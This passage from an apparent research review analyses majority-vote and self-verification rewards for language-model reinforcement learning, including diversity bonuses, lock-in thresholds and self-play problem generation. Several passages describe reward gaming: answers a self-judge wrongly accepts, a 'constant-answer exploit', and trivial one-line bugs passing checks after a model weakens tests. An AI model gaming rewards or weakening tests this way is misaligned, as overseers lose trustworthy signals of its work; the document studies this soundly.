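Here $n$ is the number of rollouts, out of $M$, that gave the answer, and $u$ is their average token entropy. The share $\hat p$ is proportional to $n/u$, so answers the model reached with more confidence count for more. DARE drops answers whose share is below a threshold and recalculates the shares of the rest.

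The bonus does less than the formula suggests. If all answers have the same entropy, $\hat p$ equals $n/M$, and the reward becomes

$$r = \big(1-\alpha(1-u)\big)\frac{n}{M} + \alpha(1-u)$$

GRPO's normalisation cancels both the added constant and the multiplier, so the bonus can matter only when answers differ in entropy.

The published results fit this. Adding the bonus to the graded reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 points, and adding it after pruning raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The graded reward has a larger effect than the bonus. When four rollouts answer 15, three answer 12 and one answers 7, all with equal entropy, the graded reward gives 12 an advantage of −0.26, compared with −1.00 under plain voting. If the entropy of the 12s were more than a quarter lower than that of the 15s, 12 would earn the highest reward.

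With DARE, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a pass@1 of 19.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% under voting, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 26.3%, compared with 24.0%. On AMC, the gains were 2.9 and 2.8 points. Each AIME gain is about one problem out of 30. Du and colleagues' main results cover only pass@1, so they don't show whether DARE keeps more problems solvable.

### How strong the push for variety must be

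Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong a push toward variety must be to prevent collapse. They model a single problem as a probability distribution over $n$ possible answers. They use "collapse" to mean lock-in, not a fall in accuracy.

In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is its current probability, and an extra term with coefficient $c$ pulls the distribution towards equal probabilities. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

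$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side rises from $1/n$, when all answers are equally likely, to $n/(4(n-1))$ at $M = 50\%$, and then falls to zero. These two values are the boundaries. With ten possible answers, they give three regimes:

| Coefficient | Stable policies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Only locked-in ones, with the leading answer above 90% |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | Both kinds, so the starting point decides |
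| Above 0.28 | Only the one that gives all ten answers equal probability |

At a coefficient of 0.2, for example, the forces balance at shares of 23.5% and 76.5%. A leading answer that starts below 23.5% loses its lead completely, while one that starts between the two shares grows to 76.5%. Lock-in is therefore easiest to prevent early, before any answer has a large share. But if the coefficient is above the upper boundary, the resulting policy is useless by itself, because the model no longer prefers any answer.

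The boundaries depend on the reward, and are about 0.36 and 0.77 for a majority-vote reward with groups of 16 and ten possible answers. By a rough comparison, the KL weight of 0.001 that Zuo and colleagues use is over 300 times too small to prevent lock-in. In this model, a higher sampling temperature doesn't prevent lock-in either, but only changes how quickly it happens.

### Before or after the normalisation

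The code can add a bonus for rare answers to the reward before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, or to the advantage afterwards. Hwang and Hwang study a bonus of $-c\ln(N/G)$, where $N$ of the $G$ rollouts gave the answer.

Near lock-in, a typical group with any disagreement has $G-1$ rollouts with the leading answer and one with another. If the bonus comes before the division, the lone rollout's reward minus the others' is

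$$c\log G - \Big(1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}\Big) = c\log(G-1) - 1$$

This is positive when $c$ exceeds $1/\log(G-1)$, which is 0.51 for eight rollouts and 0.37 for 16. When the group has only two reward values, the division keeps only the sign of the gap, so crossing the threshold reverses the whole update.

If the bonus is added after GRPO divides the vote rewards by their spread, it has to overcome a larger gap. Near lock-in the spread is small, so the division turns a gap of 1 into $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 4.1 for 16 rollouts.

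With $c = 0.6$ and eight rollouts, the advantages are:

| Group | Answer | Plain vote | Bonus before | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 15, one 12 | 15 | +0.38 | −0.38 | +0.23 |
| | 12 | −2.65 | +2.65 | −1.62 |
| Four 15, three 12, one 7 | 15 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.83 |
| | 12 | −1.00 | −1.28 | −1.00 |
| | 7 | −1.00 | +0.42 | −0.34 |

In the first group, only the earlier placement rescues 12. In the second, that placement leaves the right answer, 12, worse off and promotes 7, a wrong answer that appears only once. This happens because the bonus favours rare answers, and 12 is the second most common.

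A model whose answers are still spread out needs a smaller late bonus than one that is close to lock-in:

| Bonus placement and starting point | 8 rollouts | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, any start | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| After, answers still spread out | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| After, nearly locked in | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

(The middle row is for free-form answers. With only ten possible answers, the thresholds are somewhat higher.)

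So a late bonus needs to be two to three times as large to prevent lock-in, and three to eight times as large to undo it. The derivation assumes one leading answer with all the others equally likely, but it predicted real training well. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten-option questions with single-letter answers. They tried both placements at all four group sizes, with coefficients about 20% below and 18% to 25% above the predicted threshold. All 16 runs below the threshold locked in, and none of the 16 above it did.

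### The MATH-500 test

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that about half of the initial majorities were wrong. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. By the end, plain voting had locked in 66% to 79% of the problems that could be assessed and had not started close to lock-in. With a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% were locked in across all six seeds. With the same coefficient after the division, 62% to 77% were.

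The effect on accuracy depended on how the final answer was chosen:

| Final answer | Before training | Plain voting | Voting with early bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response (pass@1) | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Majority of 32 | 53.7% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Best of 32, picked by a scoring model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |
| Any of 32 correct (pass@32) | 81.6% | 56.1% | 71.0% |

Compared with plain voting, the bonus raised pass@32 by about 15 points and lowered pass@1 by almost 12. It slowed the loss of solvable problems but didn't stop it, since pass@32 was still well below its value before training.

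The useful range was narrow. At 0.45, all three runs mostly moved towards lock-in. At 0.8, two of the three runs kept pass@32 at about 76%, but their pass@1 fell to 24%, below the untrained model's. The third stopped giving readable answers, and nearly all its responses ran to the token limit.

Plain voting did not lose accuracy in this test, and no single answer spread across many problems. The test therefore shows that the bonus prevents lock-in on individual problems, but it does not show whether the bonus prevents a model from answering 0 to every problem.

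EVOL-RL raised pass@1 where this bonus lowered it, but the results are compatible. EVOL-RL never rewards a minority answer above a majority one, so a model trained with it can still concentrate on one answer while varying its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 0.6, which favours a model's most likely answers, whereas Hwang and Hwang tested at 1.0. Finally, plain voting could help more on the other problem sets, because the 128 problems were selected to include many wrong majorities.

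### Why a wrong leader stays in front

Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. Treating them alike means that swapping the labels 12 and 15 would simply swap their updates. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose 15 starts ahead of 12, and 12 later overtakes it.
2. Their probabilities change continuously, so at some moment they must be equal.
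3. At that moment, nothing in the update distinguishes the two answers, so they receive the same push and stay equal from then on.
4. The same reasoning works backwards in time, so they must always have been equal, which contradicts the first step.

The proof covers an entropy bonus over answers and the bonus for rare answers, before or after the division. It also appears to cover the minority reward in TTRL-Guard, because that reward depends only on vote counts. It doesn't cover DARE, because DARE also uses entropy, or EVOL-RL, which takes the reasoning into account. Either method could in principle change which answer leads, but the new leader wouldn't necessarily be correct.

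The proof covers average updates on a single problem, so sampling noise and updates from other problems can still change the order in real training. In the MATH-500 test, 14.7% of wrong majorities became right with the bonus, compared with 9.9% without it, but right majorities also became wrong slightly more often. Majority accuracy was nearly the same with and without the bonus.

### Variety across problems

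A model that always answers 12 to one problem and 40 to another has variety across problems but none within either. If both answers are right, this is the ideal result, and a bonus for variety within a problem pushes the model away from it. A bonus for variety across problems doesn't have this effect.

Ding proposes a bonus of the second sort for the two-answer model in which problems share a parameter. The bonus adds $\beta H(\bar p)$ to the objective, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of plus over the batch and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest at 50%. As long as the batch is balanced, the bonus has no effect, and each problem can settle on its own answer. If all the problems start to drift towards plus, the bonus pushes the average back towards 50%. In theory, any $\beta$ above 0.5 stops the drift.

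The prediction held on the small Transformer that compared sums of digits. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended up giving the same answer to nearly every input. Two of eight did so with a bonus weight of 0.25, and none of 24 did with weights of 0.5 or more. But accuracy still fell from 82% to about chance. The network confidently answered plus to about half the inputs and minus to the rest, following a rule unrelated to the sums. No simple feature of the input matched its answers more than 58% of the time.

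Ding traced this to how training on one problem affects the others. The strongest shared effect pushes all the answers the same way, and the bonus blocks it. The next strongest pushes some answers towards plus and others towards minus, which keeps the batch balanced, so the bonus doesn't oppose it. In simulations with only one shared parameter, there was no second effect to take over, and accuracy stayed at 78%.

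A language model probably has many such shared effects. With this bonus, it might stop answering 0 to everything and instead choose answers based on each problem's wording or length. The check for one answer spreading across problems would then miss the failure, and it would show up only on labelled problems. The bonus could also do harm where some answers really are much more common than others.

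### When variety is worth the cost

Rewarding variety helps most when something other than the model's own vote chooses the final answer. On MATH-500, plain voting scores almost 12 points higher than the variety bonus when the user sees only one response. When the system takes a majority of 32 responses, the bonus makes no clear difference. It adds about four points when a scoring model chooses among the 32, and would add 15 with a perfect checker.

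But a checker also makes the untrained model a strong competitor. With 32 responses to choose from, the untrained model beat both trained models on these problems, whether the system chose by majority vote, with a scoring model or perfectly. Any test of a variety bonus should therefore include the untrained model, with the same number of responses and the same selection method. Training is worthwhile only if it reduces sampling enough to make up for the correct answers it loses.

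## Adding a check that does not depend on agreement

A majority vote only compares a model's answers with one another, but for some problems the answers can be checked directly. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 24. If all eight rollouts answer 3 × 9 − 5, which is 22, they get full reward under a majority vote but none if the reward depends on checking the arithmetic. The arithmetic check also gives the same result for a given expression throughout training, however much the model changes.

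He and colleagues argue that such rewards can keep working for longer than votes because finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Finding an integral may take ingenuity, but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. A program may be hard to write but easy to test. The argument holds only while the model cannot influence the check, but in practice it often can.

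### How independent is the check?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improving systems learn from. Formal verifiers come first, then code execution, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence and consistency. The strongest demonstrated improvements tend to use signals near the top, though the paper describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

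| Check | What changes as the model trains | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges its own answer | The judge | The judge makes the same mistake, or training finds answers that it wrongly accepts |
| A verifier trained alongside the model | The verifier, and often its training labels | The verifier learns the mistakes in its labels |
| Code execution | Not the interpreter, but the model may write the program or the tests | The tests miss the error, or the program misreads the problem |
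| A formal proof checker | Not the checker, but the model may write the formal statement | The statement differs from the original problem |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. But if a model translates "at most five" as "fewer than five", the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Judging its own Countdown answers

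He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems and tested them on another 1,000. In the self-verification runs, the model wrote an expression and then, given a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. Other runs used the trajectory-level entropy reward or ground truth.

Self-verification reached higher accuracy than the entropy reward at both model sizes. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, apparently because the model was finding answers that its judge wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct answers kept rising.

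The paper is unclear about whether the model or a ground-truth scoring function did the judging. It describes a prompt that produces a verdict, but also says that the scoring function computes the reward. Almost certainly the model judged and the scoring function only measured how well it did. If the scoring function had supplied the reward, the reward would have been 100% accurate by definition, and the wording of the prompt would have made no difference. The paper also plots a separate "Self-Verify Reward", which it describes as the proxy reward used in training.

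The judge in this experiment was the model itself, the least independent check in the table, although He and colleagues present the experiment as evidence for external rewards, whose reliability doesn't depend on the model. The result suggests that a judge that changes with the model can support training when judging is easy. The experiment didn't test a fixed judge or include a majority-vote run for comparison.

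A reward accuracy barely above 50% sounds too low to teach anything but, as with votes, accuracy is a poor guide to how much a reward can teach. Suppose the judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If $r$ is the ground-truth reward, the expected reward is

$$f + (t-f)\,r$$

As with randomly flipped rewards, the constant drops out, and the useful signal is proportional to $t-f$, where $t$ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If 30% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones is right 62% of the time. It keeps 40% of the signal, provided its mistakes follow no pattern.

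The smaller base model learned with only one of the two prompts that He and colleagues tried. Both prompts list the rules of the puzzle, but the one that worked also tells the model not to look for its own solution and to reject empty answers and answers made of words. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with either prompt. It started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model ever reached, and ended above 80%.

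Anyone planning to use a model as its own judge should therefore first measure $t$ and $f$ on a few hundred labelled answers, using more than one prompt. Countdown doesn't need a model as judge, because a short program gives a perfect reward. Self-judging would be more valuable on problems that no program can check, which this experiment doesn't cover.

### A verifier that learns from the vote

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train one model to solve problems and to judge solutions. Each step goes as follows:

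1. Sample 32 solutions and take the most common answer as the label.
2. Have the model judge some of the solutions that reach this answer. Drop the problem unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct".
3. Have it judge a solution with the least common answer the same number of times.
4. After each "incorrect" verdict, have it write revised solutions.
5. Reward solutions and revisions that match the label. Reward verdicts that call the most common answer correct and the least common one incorrect.

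The verifier's training labels therefore come from the vote. In the group where five rollouts give the wrong answer 15 and three give the right answer 12, the filter keeps the problem if the verifier accepts three of the five 15s. The update then reinforces 15 and trains the verifier to accept 15 and reject 12. If the verifier accepts only two, the filter drops the problem, which blocks the wrong update but can't make 12 the label.

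The verifier can still improve, because across many problems the most common answer is right far more often than the rarest one. Training then tends to reward whatever distinguishes sound solutions from unsound ones.

Pan and colleagues trained three models on the MATH problems and averaged their scores over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions:

| Starting model | Before training | Majority vote | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
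|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The reported gains over voting are 4.7 to 5.9 points when the model can check and revise its answer at test time, and 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts. TTRL-Guard gained 5.1 points on the same Llama model, though with different training problems and tests.

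With CoVerRL, label accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 75% to 88%, while under plain voting it stayed around 70%. Some of that rise probably comes from the filter, which removes problems with doubtful labels. Reward accuracy stayed above 90% with CoVerRL, while under voting it fell from about 95% to 80%. Because voting declined but did not collapse, these curves don't show whether CoVerRL would prevent a collapse.

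The verifier's own accuracy also rose sharply. The last row of this table, for Qwen2.5-7B, shows how often a verifier would be right if it gave the same verdict every time, assuming that it judges the trained model's first attempts:

| Verdicts that were right | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0% | 30.9% | 12.9% |
| After training | 86.5% | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Best constant verdict | 76.8% | 52.4% | 85.4% |

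The verifier learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent on MATH-500 and AMC, but on AIME it did worse than rejecting every answer would have. It must have accepted at least three in ten of the wrong AIME answers, and votes are least reliable on those problems.

These rewards also allow the constant-answer exploit. A model that answered 0 to every problem and judged every 0 correct would earn full reward in both roles.

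### Checking votes with code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a Python interpreter to check answers. For each rollout, a verifier model reads the problem and the solution and writes a program to compute the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets more weight in the vote.

Suppose an ordinary rollout counts as one vote and a verified one counts as $\omega$ votes. In the group with five 15s and three 12s, if the programs confirm all the 12s and none of the 15s, 12 becomes the label when $3\omega > 5$, or $\omega > 1.67$. Unlike CoVerRL's filter, this weighting can turn a minority answer into the label.

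The check works best when the wrong answer, 15, came from an arithmetic error, because an interpreter doesn't repeat the error. If the model misread the problem instead, the verifier may write the same misreading into its program. The program then outputs 15, and the wrong answer wins by an even larger margin.

### When the model also writes the problems

Some systems produce their own problems as well as their own labels. In R-Zero, a method from 2025, one copy of a model (the challenger) writes mathematics problems and another (the solver) trains on them with majority-vote labels. If $s$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward for a problem is

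$$\min(s,\,1-s) - \text{a penalty for repetition}$$

The first term is largest when half the answers agree. This is meant to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but answers also split when a problem is vague or has no solution. The reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it steers training towards problems where the vote is weak.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The share of new problems that essentially repeated earlier ones, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed this because it compares only the wording of problems in the current batch. A challenger can avoid the penalty by turning an old puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

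R-Diverse translates each problem into a short Python program and penalises programs that resemble those of any earlier round. It also takes 30% of the solver's training problems from earlier rounds. Accuracy reached 52.6% after five rounds and was still rising. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. Five rounds are only 75 solver updates, though, and the labels still come from votes.

### DiagEvo

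*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver's failures to choose new problems. In its method, DiagEvo, a separate 4B model compares a response that disagrees with the label to one that agrees. It finds the first step where the two diverge and names the cause, such as failing to check that a solution lies in the allowed range. A memory stores these causes, and the challenger writes new problems that target the most frequent ones.

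DiagEvo also filters problems by their votes. The leading answer needs between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. With twelve votes, a 6-3-3 split passes and a 6-4-2 split fails.

To measure label quality, Wei and colleagues took 200 new problems in each round and had people verify the reference answers. Without the memory or the runner-up rule, Qwen3-8B-Base's label accuracy fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5, though part of that fall may be due to harder problems. On the same round-5 problems, a solver trained with the memory reached 72%, and one trained with both the memory and the rule reached 75%.

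Test accuracy still peaked and then declined. With the full method, the average over five mathematics tests rose to 72.3% in round 5, then slipped to 72.0% and 71.4%. Without the memory, the average peaked earlier and lower, at 69.5% in round 3, and fell to 68.0% by round 7. Each round has at most 12 solver updates, and the reported checkpoint was chosen using 600 labelled problems.

The memory seems to keep the problems useful for longer. Without it, their average length grew from 46 to 169 words, partly through story text that added no new mathematics. With it, the average stayed near 73 words after round 2. But DiagEvo marks a weakness as mastered once the solver's answers to the relevant problems agree at least 70% of the time on average, so a solver that has learned to make the same mistake consistently would pass, as would many of its wrong labels.

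### Checking invented problems by running them

Absolute Zero, another 2025 method, checks every answer by running code instead of taking a vote. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

Absolute Zero has more reliable labels than R-Zero, but it scored lower in mathematics than R-Zero did after three rounds. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Absolute Zero averaged 46.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base and 52.7% on Qwen3-8B-Base, against 49.1% and 54.7% for R-Zero. The likely reason is that Absolute Zero practises on code and R-Zero on mathematics. By the fifth round, R-Zero's 4B model had fallen below Absolute Zero's score.

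Executing code also doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's developers saw the model drift towards trivial programs that just return their input. Rewarding difficulty can instead push the model towards problems that nobody can solve.

In a small experiment with the same kind of loop, Liu and colleagues estimated how much a model could learn from each round's problems. Their measure adds up the extra prediction error a model makes while it is still learning the data. Trivial problems score low because there is little to learn, and random problems score low because training doesn't help the model predict them. The score fluctuated wildly instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the problems narrowed to a few patterns. The measure is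 new and not yet widely validated, but the finding that the solver got worse doesn't depend on it.

### Filtering problems or checking answers

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated two jobs that execution can do. It can reward the solver's answers, and it can filter the problems before the solver sees them. Their filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They trained models to predict program outputs in Python and in a tiny artificial language where every expression has exactly one value:

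| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Execution | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Execution | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

(Ranges cover two versions of the reward for writing problems.)

Without the filter, even the execution reward failed in Python, because the model wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals. These programs had no stable answer to learn. The model can't write such programs in the artificial language, where the execution reward kept accuracy near its starting level.

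Even a small share of failing programs getting past the filter did damage that a test set would not have shown. When the filter let through 5% of them, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind collapsed only when the share reached 40%.

A strict filter is not enough in general to keep training stable with an agreement reward, although Pu and colleagues conclude that it is. Every DAPO problem has one fixed integer answer, yet training on those problems with a voting reward collapsed repeatedly. Pu and colleagues may have seen stable training because the model's votes are mostly right when it predicts the output of a short program, or because their runs were too short to reach collapse. A filter like this is still an easy safeguard for any training loop in which the model invents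 its own problems.

Running code can also check both tasks and solutions in real software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a 32B model break working code, weaken the tests to hide the damage, and then repair the code. A repair succeeds if the code passes the restored tests. Before using a bug for training, the system confirms that the bug makes previously passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the failure.

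The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests built from real software problems. It scored higher throughout than a model trained on human-written problem descriptions. But when the instructions asked only for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and these passed every check. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes produced better training problems. Rewarding bugs of the right difficulty added almost no benefit.

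### Where no cheap check exists

In mathematics, the available check depends on the type of problem. A program can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, and can often settle a small counting problem by listing every case. For a GSM8K word problem, a program can check the arithmetic but not whether the arithmetic matches the story. For many AMC geometry problems, there is no simple way to check an answer without solving the problem again.

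Proof checkers can be used on more problems if the problems are first translated into formal statements. According to He and colleagues, the AlphaProof system trained on millions of mathematics problems translated by software. This approach requires faithful translations instead of answers, and the translations are hard to check automatically. A contest problem that asks for a number must also be restated with a candidate answer before there is anything to prove.

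Outside mathematics and code, the best available check is often another model's opinion. Chen and colleagues give creative writing, dialogue and the choice of research questions as examples. They describe a test built from 1,099 research proposals with reviewers' ratings. Twelve leading models consistently judged the proposals too favourably. Training with such a judge would reward proposals that sound convincing.

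Ordinary text is a partial substitute. He and colleagues describe methods that hide the next word or passage of an existing document, let the model reason, and reward it for predicting what comes next. The document doesn't change as the model trains, so the reward can't drift the way votes do. But these methods also reward the model for correctly predicting text that is wrong.
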